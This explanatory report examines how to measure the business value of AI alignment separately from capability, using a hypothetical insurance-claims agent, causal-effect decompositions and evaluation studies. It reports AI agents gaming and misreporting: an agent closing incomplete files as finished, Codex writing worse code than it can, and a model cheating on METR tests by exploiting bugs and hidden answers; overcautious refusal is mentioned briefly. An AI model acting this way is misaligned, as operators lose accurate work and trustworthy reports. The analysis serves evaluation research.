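# Measuring the business value of AI alignment and separating it from capability

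## What it means to say that alignment earns money

The business value of AI alignment is the money someone earns or saves because an AI model does what the people responsible for it want. Some AI developers say they earn more because their models behave well. This claim is hard to check because a well-behaved model may also be very capable, and customers pay one price for both qualities.

A developer is a company that trains a model and sells access to it, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude. An operator is a business that builds a product or process on a developer's model. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, files or code. For example, a hypothetical insurer is an operator whose agent handles 10,000 claims a month. The agent reads policies, writes to garages and approves or refuses payment.

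Developers make a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, and it shapes both how the model behaves and how much of its skill a customer can use. Much of the difficulty in pricing alignment arises because one round of post-training can change both at once.

### A test that separates alignment from capability

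Popular definitions of alignment are too loose to be much use for measurement. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) described it as the idea that AI should be harmless and act in keeping with human values and intent. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described it as making sure that AI systems do what humans request. But a model too weak to do damage would count as harmless, and a model that fails a request may only lack the ability to fulfil it. Researchers are often no more exact. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values.

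OpenAI's researchers proposed something more usable in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on Codex, a model that writes programs. Informally, a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want done and "chooses" not to do it. A system without the ability is "just incompetent". The quotation marks around "chooses" are the paper's own, and its appendix replaces the word with conditions that an experimenter can check. A model is misaligned if it produces output B where the user would prefer output A, and

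1. the model is capable of producing A, and
2. the model is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" if better prompting, or further training on far less data than the original training used, brings the skill out. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at some other task that requires the skill. The researchers offered the whole test for misalignment as a set of sufficient conditions, so a case that doesn't meet them may still be misalignment.

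They then tried it on Codex. Codex wrote buggier code after a prompt with subtle bugs than after a clean one, so it was able to do better. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The evidence is weakest for the second condition, which rests partly on the researchers' assumption that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction. They also noted that Codex might instead do worse on buggy prompts because they are so unlike its training data. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes similar behaviour in newer code models, which exploit cues in their context in ways that conflict with what their developers intended.

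A definition of alignment for business use has to cover more people than the user. Alignment is how far a model does what its developer, operator and users legitimately intend, within the limits they set, when it is able to. Capability is what a model can do under conditions that draw out its best work. The word "legitimately" matters to the insurer because its claimants are users, and they sometimes want the agent to pay for damage that never happened.

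Suppose two of the insurer's claims go wrong. The first is for a flooded kitchen, under a policy that the customer changed twice during the year, and the agent applies the wrong excess. The insurer's engineers give it hints, worked examples and a cleaner copy of the policy, but it still gets the sum wrong, so as far as anyone can tell this is a capability failure.

The other concerns a dented car. The garage has not sent its estimate, so the agent marks the documents as complete and closes the file, which now looks finished. On similar claims the same agent has chased the estimate and waited. Asked separately whether this file is complete, it answers correctly that it is not. It could have done the job, and it could tell which outcome the insurer wanted, so this is an alignment failure. (An agent that refuses a perfectly ordinary claim it could have settled fails in the same way, from the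 side of too much caution.)

Both failures appear in the insurer's accounts as a complaint, a reopened file and an hour of someone's time, but they need different remedies. A more capable model would probably handle the flooded kitchen claim correctly. It might not help with the dented car claim, or it might produce a false closure that is harder to spot.

### From behaviour to money

Better alignment can reach a company's accounts by several routes, and greater capability can travel nearly all of them too.

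| Route | What better alignment changes at the insurer | How capability could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| More finished work | The agent stops closing files early, so fewer come back | The agent solves claims that used to defeat it |
| Less supervision | Staff check one file in twenty (500 a month) instead of one in five (2,000) | Staff check less because the agent makes fewer honest mistakes |
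| Fewer losses | The agent stays out of records and payments that the insurer has put off limits | The agent understands complicated limits that it used to misread |
| Higher prices or retention | The insurer pays more for the model, or renews, because it behaves predictably | The insurer pays more because the model does more |
| Permission to sell at all | A regulator or a cautious board allows the agent to handle claims | The agent reaches the accuracy that the regulator demands |

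The first three gains go to the operator. The developer benefits financially only if the operator pays more, buys more or stays a customer longer, so the insurer can save money without increasing the developer's revenue.

Anthropic's share prospectus suggests what the losses might be. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted warnings that models could act against a user's original intent, for instance by getting into other companies' systems, and that people harmed by the models could sue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quoted a passage telling investors that Anthropic might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". These are risks listed by a company's lawyers, without probabilities or amounts, and some would follow from ordinary error as easily as from misalignment.

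A reputation for alignment may be enough to win permission to sell. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give access to its archives. According to Smart and colleagues, it chose them because Anthropic claimed that Constitutional AI, its method of training a model against written principles, produces value-aligned models. They say nobody had evaluated that claim independently. Three of the six researchers work for Google, a competitor of Anthropic, so a second account of the purchase would be useful. If their account is right, the sale shows that a claim of alignment has commercial value, but not whether aligned behaviour does.

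### Who says that alignment pays

Anthropic makes the claim most prominently. Researchers who had left OpenAI, worried that it would not develop AI safely, founded the company in 2021. It priced its first public share offering on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, Wang and Soni quoted its central sentence on the subject, in which the company says it believes that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it".

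Elsewhere in the same draft, Anthropic is much less confident. It described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, in Wang and Soni's summary, and did not disclose how much it spends on them. It called the safety work "resource-intensive" and attributed customers' usage, and so its revenue, to the release of new models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quoted a broader disclaimer from the public version: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit.

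The missing spending figure matters more than the wording, because without it nobody outside the company can calculate a return. The wording deserves less weight because companies write prospectuses to sell shares and to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reasons to include both the hopeful sentence and the cautious one largely regardless of the evidence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the argument for years. He told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about the model not behaving unpredictably or making facts up. In December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarized him as saying that commercial success follows from the goal of building safe AI, because enterprises want models they can easily control and understand. That summary drew on an interview in Kahn's profile, *Anthropic is all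 in on ‘AI safety’* (2025), whose headline credited the safety focus with helping to win over big business.

In February 2026, Amodei admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Fortune (2025), in an article it later updated, quotes him as saying that the company is under great commercial pressure and makes it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff we do". This seems to contradict his other position, but they can both be true, since safety work may bring in customers and still cost more than they pay for it, or bring them in only after the company has had to pay for the work. Amodei has given no figures that would show which is the case.

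Other observers explain the same success without alignment. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile, noted that most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that build on its models, and concluded that the business would rise and fall "on the strength of the technology". Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the public filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, attributed slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to models that had lost ground to OpenAI's in practical quality, and expected a better model to restore growth. This evidence doesn't clearly rule out alignment, because a customer who finds a model worse in practice may dislike its behaviour, its capability or both. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, which would be a matter of sales strategy rather than of alignment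 or capability.

### The dispute over human feedback

People in AI safety had this argument earlier, and in more technical detail, over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers people picked. Researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models partly as a first step in alignment. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022.

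On January 25, 2023, Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Critics had accused this alignment work of hastening dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

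A reader found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The reader wrote that RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that much else had changed. ChatGPT was offered directly to the public, whereas GPT-3 had mainly served software developers, and it was much easier to access. The underlying model had also improved significantly, and people had not noticed how good these models already were. Another participant thought the free, convenient chat window explained most of the excitement.

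Both sides then looked for a cleaner comparison, and two models OpenAI had sold came close to providing one. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest. Commenters pointed out that RLHF might not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI might also have given the newer model different data or other improvements.

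A few weeks later the reader cited a new example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had become notorious for hostile replies. The reader called it "economically unviable" and took it to show what happens when a company uses the next best method instead of RLHF. That inference relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another commenter's point doesn't depend on that guess. Two models can score almost the same on benign test questions but differ greatly in what they earn once hostile users have access to them.

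Christiano and the reader narrowed their disagreement. The reader put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to accept that as ChatGPT's effect. They never settled how much of the effect was due to RLHF, though the reader claimed at least half. In a footnote added much later, Christiano still held that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with the training that would have replaced it.

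Christiano was asking what RLHF adds over its nearest substitute, training on good dialogues. That substitute is also a way of getting a model to do what users want, so he could be right about RLHF even if alignment as a whole was worth a lot of money. The reader could also be right, and some of the gain could still be skill that RLHF had made easier to use. Christiano warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

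### Decisions that depend on the answer

Whether alignment earns money matters most directly for research budgets. According to Anthropic's own figure, reported by Wang and Soni, safety work used roughly 6% of the company's research computing in one week that it sampled in July 2026. If customers pay for alignment, a developer can raise that share and expect to recover some of the money. If they pay only for capability, the developer has to fund the work out of conviction or because a law requires it, and bear any alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money it gives up to make a model aligned.

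A buyer faces a smaller version of the problem. Suppose a developer offers the insurer a more expensive model and advertises it as more trustworthy. If most of the insurer's failed claims resemble the flooded kitchen, better alignment won't fix them. If most resemble the dented car, better alignment may be worth a lot, and the insurer needs to know whether the new model closes fewer files early or just comes from a company with a good reputation.

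For governments, the question is whether the market will supply alignment without intervention. Competition should produce a fair amount if alignment earns money for the company that provides it, but buyers can reward only what they can see. OpenAI's researchers warned in the Codex paper that a capable, misaligned model trained on user approval might write code that looks good even on careful inspection and still does something harmful. Some of the damage would also fall on people who never bought the model. Anthropic warned in a filing, quoted in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, that misaligned systems could "erode the trust that makes complex economic and social systems function". The insurer has no reason to pay the developer for protecting that trust, except where losing it would affect the insurer's own claims.

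## Defining the effect to be measured

Semafor summarized Amodei as claiming that commercial success follows from building safe AI, which could mean at least three things. Customers may pay more for a model that behaves better than an equally capable one. The work that made the model behave better may also have made it more capable. Or customers may buy from the company because of its reputation for safety, whatever its models are like. People call all three "the value of alignment", although they can differ greatly in size, and one can be positive while another is negative.

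We can write value as a function V(c, a), where c is capability and a is alignment. For the insurer, V is the monthly profit it would make from handling claims if its agent ran on a model with capability c and alignment a. Suppose the insurer can choose between an older and a newer model, each available in a weakly and a strongly aligned version.

| Monthly profit | Weak alignment | Strong alignment |
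|---|---|---|
| Older model | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Newer model | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The newer model can complete claims that the older one cannot, so the insurer has more work that staff could stop checking if the model behaved well.

In any one month the insurer uses one model and sees one of these profits. The other three are counterfactuals, meaning the profits it would have made with the same claims and staff but a different model. Saying that alignment earned the insurer money means comparing an observed profit with an unobserved one, so much of the work of measurement is finding a good estimate of the unobserved profit. The insurer can get part of the way by running two models on copies of the same closed claims. But the copies contain only the garages' replies to the original model's letters, not the replies they would have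 sent to a different model's letters.

### The direct effect at fixed capability

The direct effect is the difference in value that alignment makes while capability stays the same. It equals V(c, a1) − V(c, a0), where c is capability, a1 is strong alignment and a0 is weak alignment. For the insurer, it is $15,000 a month on the older model and $50,000 on the newer one.

Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. James Robins was making such comparisons in 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the effect as Y(x, z) − Y(x′, z), where Y is the outcome, x and x′ are two settings of the cause, and z is the level at which the experimenter holds the other variables. Pearl warns that unless the relationships are linear, the answer can depend on z, so z should match the policy under study. An insurer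 that has already moved to the newer model should therefore use $50,000. The $15,000 figure applies to a firm that will stay on the older model, perhaps because it is cheaper.

Pearl cites an American court's ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". A buyer asks a similar question when two models can do the same work and one costs more because it behaves better. If the profits in the table exclude that price difference, the insurer could pay up to $50,000 a month extra for the strongly aligned version of the newer model without being worse off.

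All of this assumes that alignment can vary while capability doesn't. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. The paper compared 14 models on a shopping task that all of them could do well, with scores only 0.07 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ability to identify which task the user wanted done varied almost threefold. On two tests where the models' skill did vary, 39% of the variation in this kind of alignment was unrelated to capability, though the statistical evidence was weaker on one of them. But the paper defines alignment narrowly. Working out what a user wants may itself be a skill, so a sceptic could count some of that threefold gap as capability.

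Capability also can't be held completely fixed in practice, because nobody can test all of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes training methods that target ten alignment failures. The researchers checked that the methods preserved capability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and acknowledged that the methods might have harmed skills they didn't measure. A model could pass those checks and still have become worse at a task such as reading a garage's estimate.

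### The total effect of alignment work

A developer can't buy alignment by itself, because the researchers, data and training runs it pays for may also change capability. The total effect of alignment work on profit, by all routes, is V(c′, a1) − V(c, a0), where V is profit, c and a0 are the capability and alignment the model would have had without the work, and c′ and a1 are the capability and alignment it has with the work. When alignment work changes profit by changing capability, statisticians call capability a mediator and the process mediation.

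Alignment training can raise or lower capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes replacing 5% of a model's training mix with alignment-focused data and comparing the result with a baseline trained using the same amount of computing. The aligned model scored 76.2% against the baseline's 71.5% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The researchers claimed only that the alignment training did not damage capability. That is sensible, because comparing one model with one baseline provides little evidence that the training caused the improvement.

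*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points after researchers added alignment material to the first large-scale stage of training. General knowledge and instruction-following held up, but the models sometimes did worse on reasoning tests. Some of the fall may have come from a change in the order of the training data rather than from the alignment material.

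In the insurer's table, if one programme of alignment work turned the older, weakly aligned model into the newer, strongly aligned one, the total effect would be the full $80,000 a month. If a different programme made the newer model strongly aligned but reduced its capability to the older model's level, monthly profit would drop from $50,000 to $35,000. The total effect would be −$15,000, even though strong alignment raises profit at either level of capability. A developer that looked only at the direct effect would fund this second programme and leave its customer worse off.

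The total effect is the right quantity for deciding whether to fund alignment work. Pearl illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a drug that gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A health service deciding whether the drug helps its patients, given how they use aspirin now, needs the total effect. To decide whether patients on the drug should take aspirin, it needs the drug's direct effect with aspirin and without.

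A developer may also want to know how much of the total came through capability, because it might be able to buy the same capability for less elsewhere. Pearl's "natural" direct effect is designed for questions like this. It holds capability at the level the model would have had without the alignment work, instead of at a level the experimenter chooses. In the $80,000 case, that level is the older model's, so the natural direct effect is $15,000. The natural indirect effect is what the extra capability would have earned under weak alignment, which is $30,000.

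These add up to only $45,000. The missing $35,000 is what Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, call mediated interaction. This gain arises only if the work raised capability and alignment is worth more in a more capable model. Traditional methods of mediation analysis assume no such interaction, as *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out, so they would give the insurer a misleading answer.

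A natural effect is harder to observe than to define. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. Here, that would mean building a model with the behaviour that the alignment work produced and the capability the model would have had without that work. A developer can try to approximate this with matched versions that share a base and differ, as far as possible, only in alignment, but an outsider usually can't.

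### The effect of a reputation for safety

A developer's reputation for safety can change its sales even when its model stays the same. If S(c, a, r) is the developer's sales given the model's capability c, the model's alignment a, and the developer's reputation for safety r, then the effect of reputation changing from r0 to r1 is S(c, a, r1) − S(c, a, r0), with c and a held constant.

Something close to this happened in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. By Saturday, February 28, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates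 from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower that Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Its in-app subscription revenue rose an estimated 28% and then 25%.

The model did not become better aligned over that weekend, so direct and total effects can't explain the jump. But reputation may not explain all of it. Lee notes that Claude had recently gained a feature for importing a user's memory from other chatbots. By February 22, Claude had also climbed most of the way up from 124th place in Apple's rankings. TechSpot's *Claude is the top free app on iPhone right now* mentions a Super Bowl advertisement in which Anthropic mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Some of the people leaving ChatGPT were angry about a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump, a political grievance that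 is weak evidence of their views on AI safety.

The advertisement may be a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes their correlation misleading. It may have improved Anthropic's image and also sold subscriptions by reminding people that Claude exists. Comparisons between insurers could have the same problem. Well-run insurers might be the ones that choose cautious models, and they might also settle claims profitably because their staff are good. Someone comparing insurers would then attribute to the models profits that the staff had earned.

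A reputation for safety can also lose a company sales. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described these steps as a threat to Anthropic's growth. They don't seem to have driven business customers away. Ramp (2026), which counts companies' card and invoice payments made through its own services, found that adoption of Anthropic's products sped up the following month. But Axios had already attributed much of the company's popularity with businesses to new products, so the faster adoption isn't clear evidence that customers rewarded the refusal.

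The reputation effect matters to a developer deciding whether to make or keep a public commitment, and to an investor who wants to know how much a scandal would hurt sales. The insurer should mostly ignore it when choosing a model, unless its own customers or its regulator care which company supplies the agent.

### Dividing a gain between alignment and capability

Suppose the insurer moves from the older, weakly aligned model to the newer, strongly aligned one. Its monthly profit rises by $80,000, and a director asks how much of that is due to alignment.

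One way to divide the gain is to imagine the upgrade in two steps. If alignment improves first, profit rises from $20,000 to $35,000 and then to $100,000, so alignment is credited with $15,000 and capability with $65,000. If capability improves first, profit rises from $20,000 to $50,000 and then to $100,000, so capability is credited with $30,000 and alignment with $50,000. Alignment's share is 19% in the first order and 63% in the second. The insurer didn't upgrade in steps, so we can't tell from its accounts which split is right.

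Economists have a standard way of dealing with this, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, one adds the players in every possible order and averages how much each one adds on joining. With alignment and capability as the players, there are only two orders, so alignment gets ($15,000 + $50,000) / 2 = $32,500, and capability gets $47,500.

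*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses the same method to divide the credit for progress in image recognition between better algorithms and more computing power and data. The shares depended on the order in which the old algorithms, computing power and data were replaced with the new, so the paper averages over all the orders. It recommends this average, the Shapley value, because no other method satisfies several reasonable conditions at once, including that the shares add up to the whole gain. The shares still varied with the systems compared. Algorithms got 65% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet, a famous early system, to one later system, and 41% for the improvement from AlexNet to another.

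Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60 to 95% of the gains in language modelling to greater computing scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They cautioned that the contributions were hard to separate because developers had tended to introduce better algorithms and larger scale at the same time. Alignment and capability are hard to separate for the same reason when a developer improves both with each release. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated that two innovations accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, and that the benefit of both depended on scale. When an algorithm helps much more at larger scale, any division of the gain between algorithm and scale is somewhat arbitrary.

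The insurer's $32,500 is arbitrary in this way too. Alignment alone would add $15,000 and capability alone $30,000. The other $35,000 appears only when both improve, and the Shapley method assigns half of it to each. That is a reasonable rule for sharing a bonus between two teams, but no fact about the claims department determines the equal split.

The share also depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose the newer model's capability consists of better reading and better arithmetic, and neither is useful to the insurer without the other. There are now three players, which can be added in six orders. Alignment adds $15,000 in four of those orders and $50,000 in the two where it comes last, so its Shapley value falls to about $26,700, even though every profit in the table is unchanged.

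Whether alignment and capability reinforce each other depends partly on the units. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that people can measure an interaction in differences or in ratios. In dollars, strong alignment is worth more than three times as much on the newer model as on the older one. As a ratio, it multiplies profit by 1.75 on the older model and by 2 on the newer. The insurer should use differences because it pays its bills in dollars, but a consultant who reported only the ratios could truthfully say that alignment works about equally well on both models.

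When alignment and capability reinforce each other, no single percentage of the gain is "due to alignment", but the comparisons within the table are still well defined. Moving to the newer, strongly aligned model is worth $80,000, and better alignment is worth $50,000 to an insurer that already has the newer model, but no purchase open to the insurer would earn it $32,500.

### Choices to write down before measuring

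Someone who sees the results before choosing a comparison can pick whichever of these figures suits them and truthfully call it the value of alignment. Writing down the comparison before collecting data reduces this risk.

The first step is to choose a comparison model, which should be the one the insurer would otherwise use. That may be a slightly less aligned model and is unlikely to be one with no alignment training. Christiano and his critic disagreed about RLHF partly because they chose different comparison models. A poor choice can distort the result more than any other factor. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an earlier estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold, depending on whether it used an easy or a difficult performance threshold.

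The written description should also cover the prompts, tools and checks around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same surrounding software raised one model's score to the top of one alignment measure and left another model's score unchanged. If the insurer tests one model with a rule against closing incomplete files and the other without it, the difference in profit may come from the rule.

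The users matter because good behaviour is worth more with some people than with others. A model that resists manipulation may earn nothing extra when all claimants are honest, but save a great deal when some are fraudsters. The period matters because some costs appear later. If the agent closes a file too early in March, that looks like a saving until the customer complains in May. Sensor Tower's figures for Claude covered a few days, and Axios called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

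Finally, the definition must specify whose profit counts, since the insurer, the developer and the claimants can gain or lose separately. The insurer might define the effect as the difference in its own monthly profit between using the strongly and weakly aligned versions of the newer model. The comparison would cover motor and household claims from its existing customers from January to June, with the same prompts, tools and payment limits for both versions.

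## Measuring success on long tasks

The insurer's monthly profit is slow to reflect a change of model, and it also varies with storms and repair prices. The share of long tasks that the insurer's agent completes could serve as an earlier indicator. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has made this kind of measurement well known. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

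Long tasks might reveal alignment because small departures from instructions add up. Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 steps, such as looking up a clause or writing to a garage, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the claim, the agent gets about 37% of claims right (0.99^100).

Now suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the 1% error rate come from departures from instructions, as in the dented-car claim, and the other 0.8 come from inability, as in the flooded-kitchen claim.

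| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (both causes) | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.8% (no departures) | 92% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.2% (no inability) | 98% | 82% | 55% |

Removing the departures from instructions adds about 2 points to the completion rate on a ten-step claim and 8 points on a 100-step claim, so departures are easier to see on longer tasks. But removing the inability adds 45 points at 100 steps. An insurer that sees its completion rate on 100-step claims rise from 37% to 45% can't tell whether its new model has no departures or departs as often as before but has cut its inability from 0.8 points per step to 0.6.

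With these error rates, the gain from removing departures peaks at around 110 steps and then shrinks, because most very long claims would fail from inability anyway. The gain is also larger in a more capable agent. If an agent never failed from inability, removing departures would raise completion at 100 steps from 82% to 100%, a gain of 18 points instead of 8. Alignment was worth more on the insurer's newer model for the same reason.

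Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Some catch and correct their own mistakes, which raises the completion rate, while others get worse as they go. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that failure compounds non-linearly with task length. It describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer interaction history, mainly because the agents lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. An agent that can't keep track of an instruction for 100 steps lacks a skill, so some of what a customer would see as departure from instructions on long tasks is really inability.

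The arithmetic also holds only if every departure causes the task to fail. Some departures instead make a task look complete when it isn't, and these caused METR serious trouble in 2026.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this 50% horizon, and a stricter 80% one, for leading models on more than a hundred software tasks.

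METR first times skilled people on the tasks. It then runs each model on each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

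An insurer can't use an agent that fails half the time, and an agent with a long 50% horizon may be reliable enough for the insurer only on much shorter tasks. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute, as in the arithmetic above, a model would reach 99% success only on tasks about 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, that is roughly ten minutes.

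The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) reported that one way of correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

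So the trend is more reliable than any one model's time horizon. Comparing two models on the same tasks is probably also more reliable than either horizon alone, because an error in the human times would shift both horizons similarly.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had run with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task disallows, to improve a score without solving the task as intended. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the answer.

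METR normally scores a cheating attempt as a failure. For Sol it also worked out what would happen under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

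The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant one for an operator, because a claim isn't finished if an agent closes it by tampering with the record. That figure may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly where it used a workaround. The figure of over 270 hours may overstate Sol's ability, because it counts every workaround as skill.

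The gap between the two does not measure the value of alignment. If OpenAI had trained the cheating out of Sol, the model would have had to attempt those tasks honestly, and nobody knows how many it would have completed. Its score on a test that checked only the final result could well have fallen. A completion rate can therefore go down when alignment improves, which the arithmetic with 100 steps does not show.

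METR added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It judged that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information.

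METR's later work hasn't made the indicator any simpler. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks and stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". That update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities had kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Many insurance claims also require judgement, so a time horizon based on coding tasks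 may overstate how well an agent would handle claims.

### Clean success

An operator can avoid choosing between METR's three rules by recording, for every task, whether the outcome was right and whether the agent followed the operator's own rules. A task is a clean success if both are true.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much difference this makes. They work for Amadeus, which sells technology to the travel industry, and they used tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent has a written policy to follow, and the benchmark scores it largely on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The researchers ran three models four times on each task. They then counted a success only if the agent had also passed six further checks:

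- its actions complied with the policy
- it described the policy correctly
- it had really done what it said it had done
- it reported data accurately
- it respected the customer's stated wishes
- it answered the customer's questions, or explained why it couldn't

Each check is all or nothing, and failing one turns the whole task into a failure.

| Model | Shop: success | Shop: clean | Airline: success | Airline: clean |
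|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

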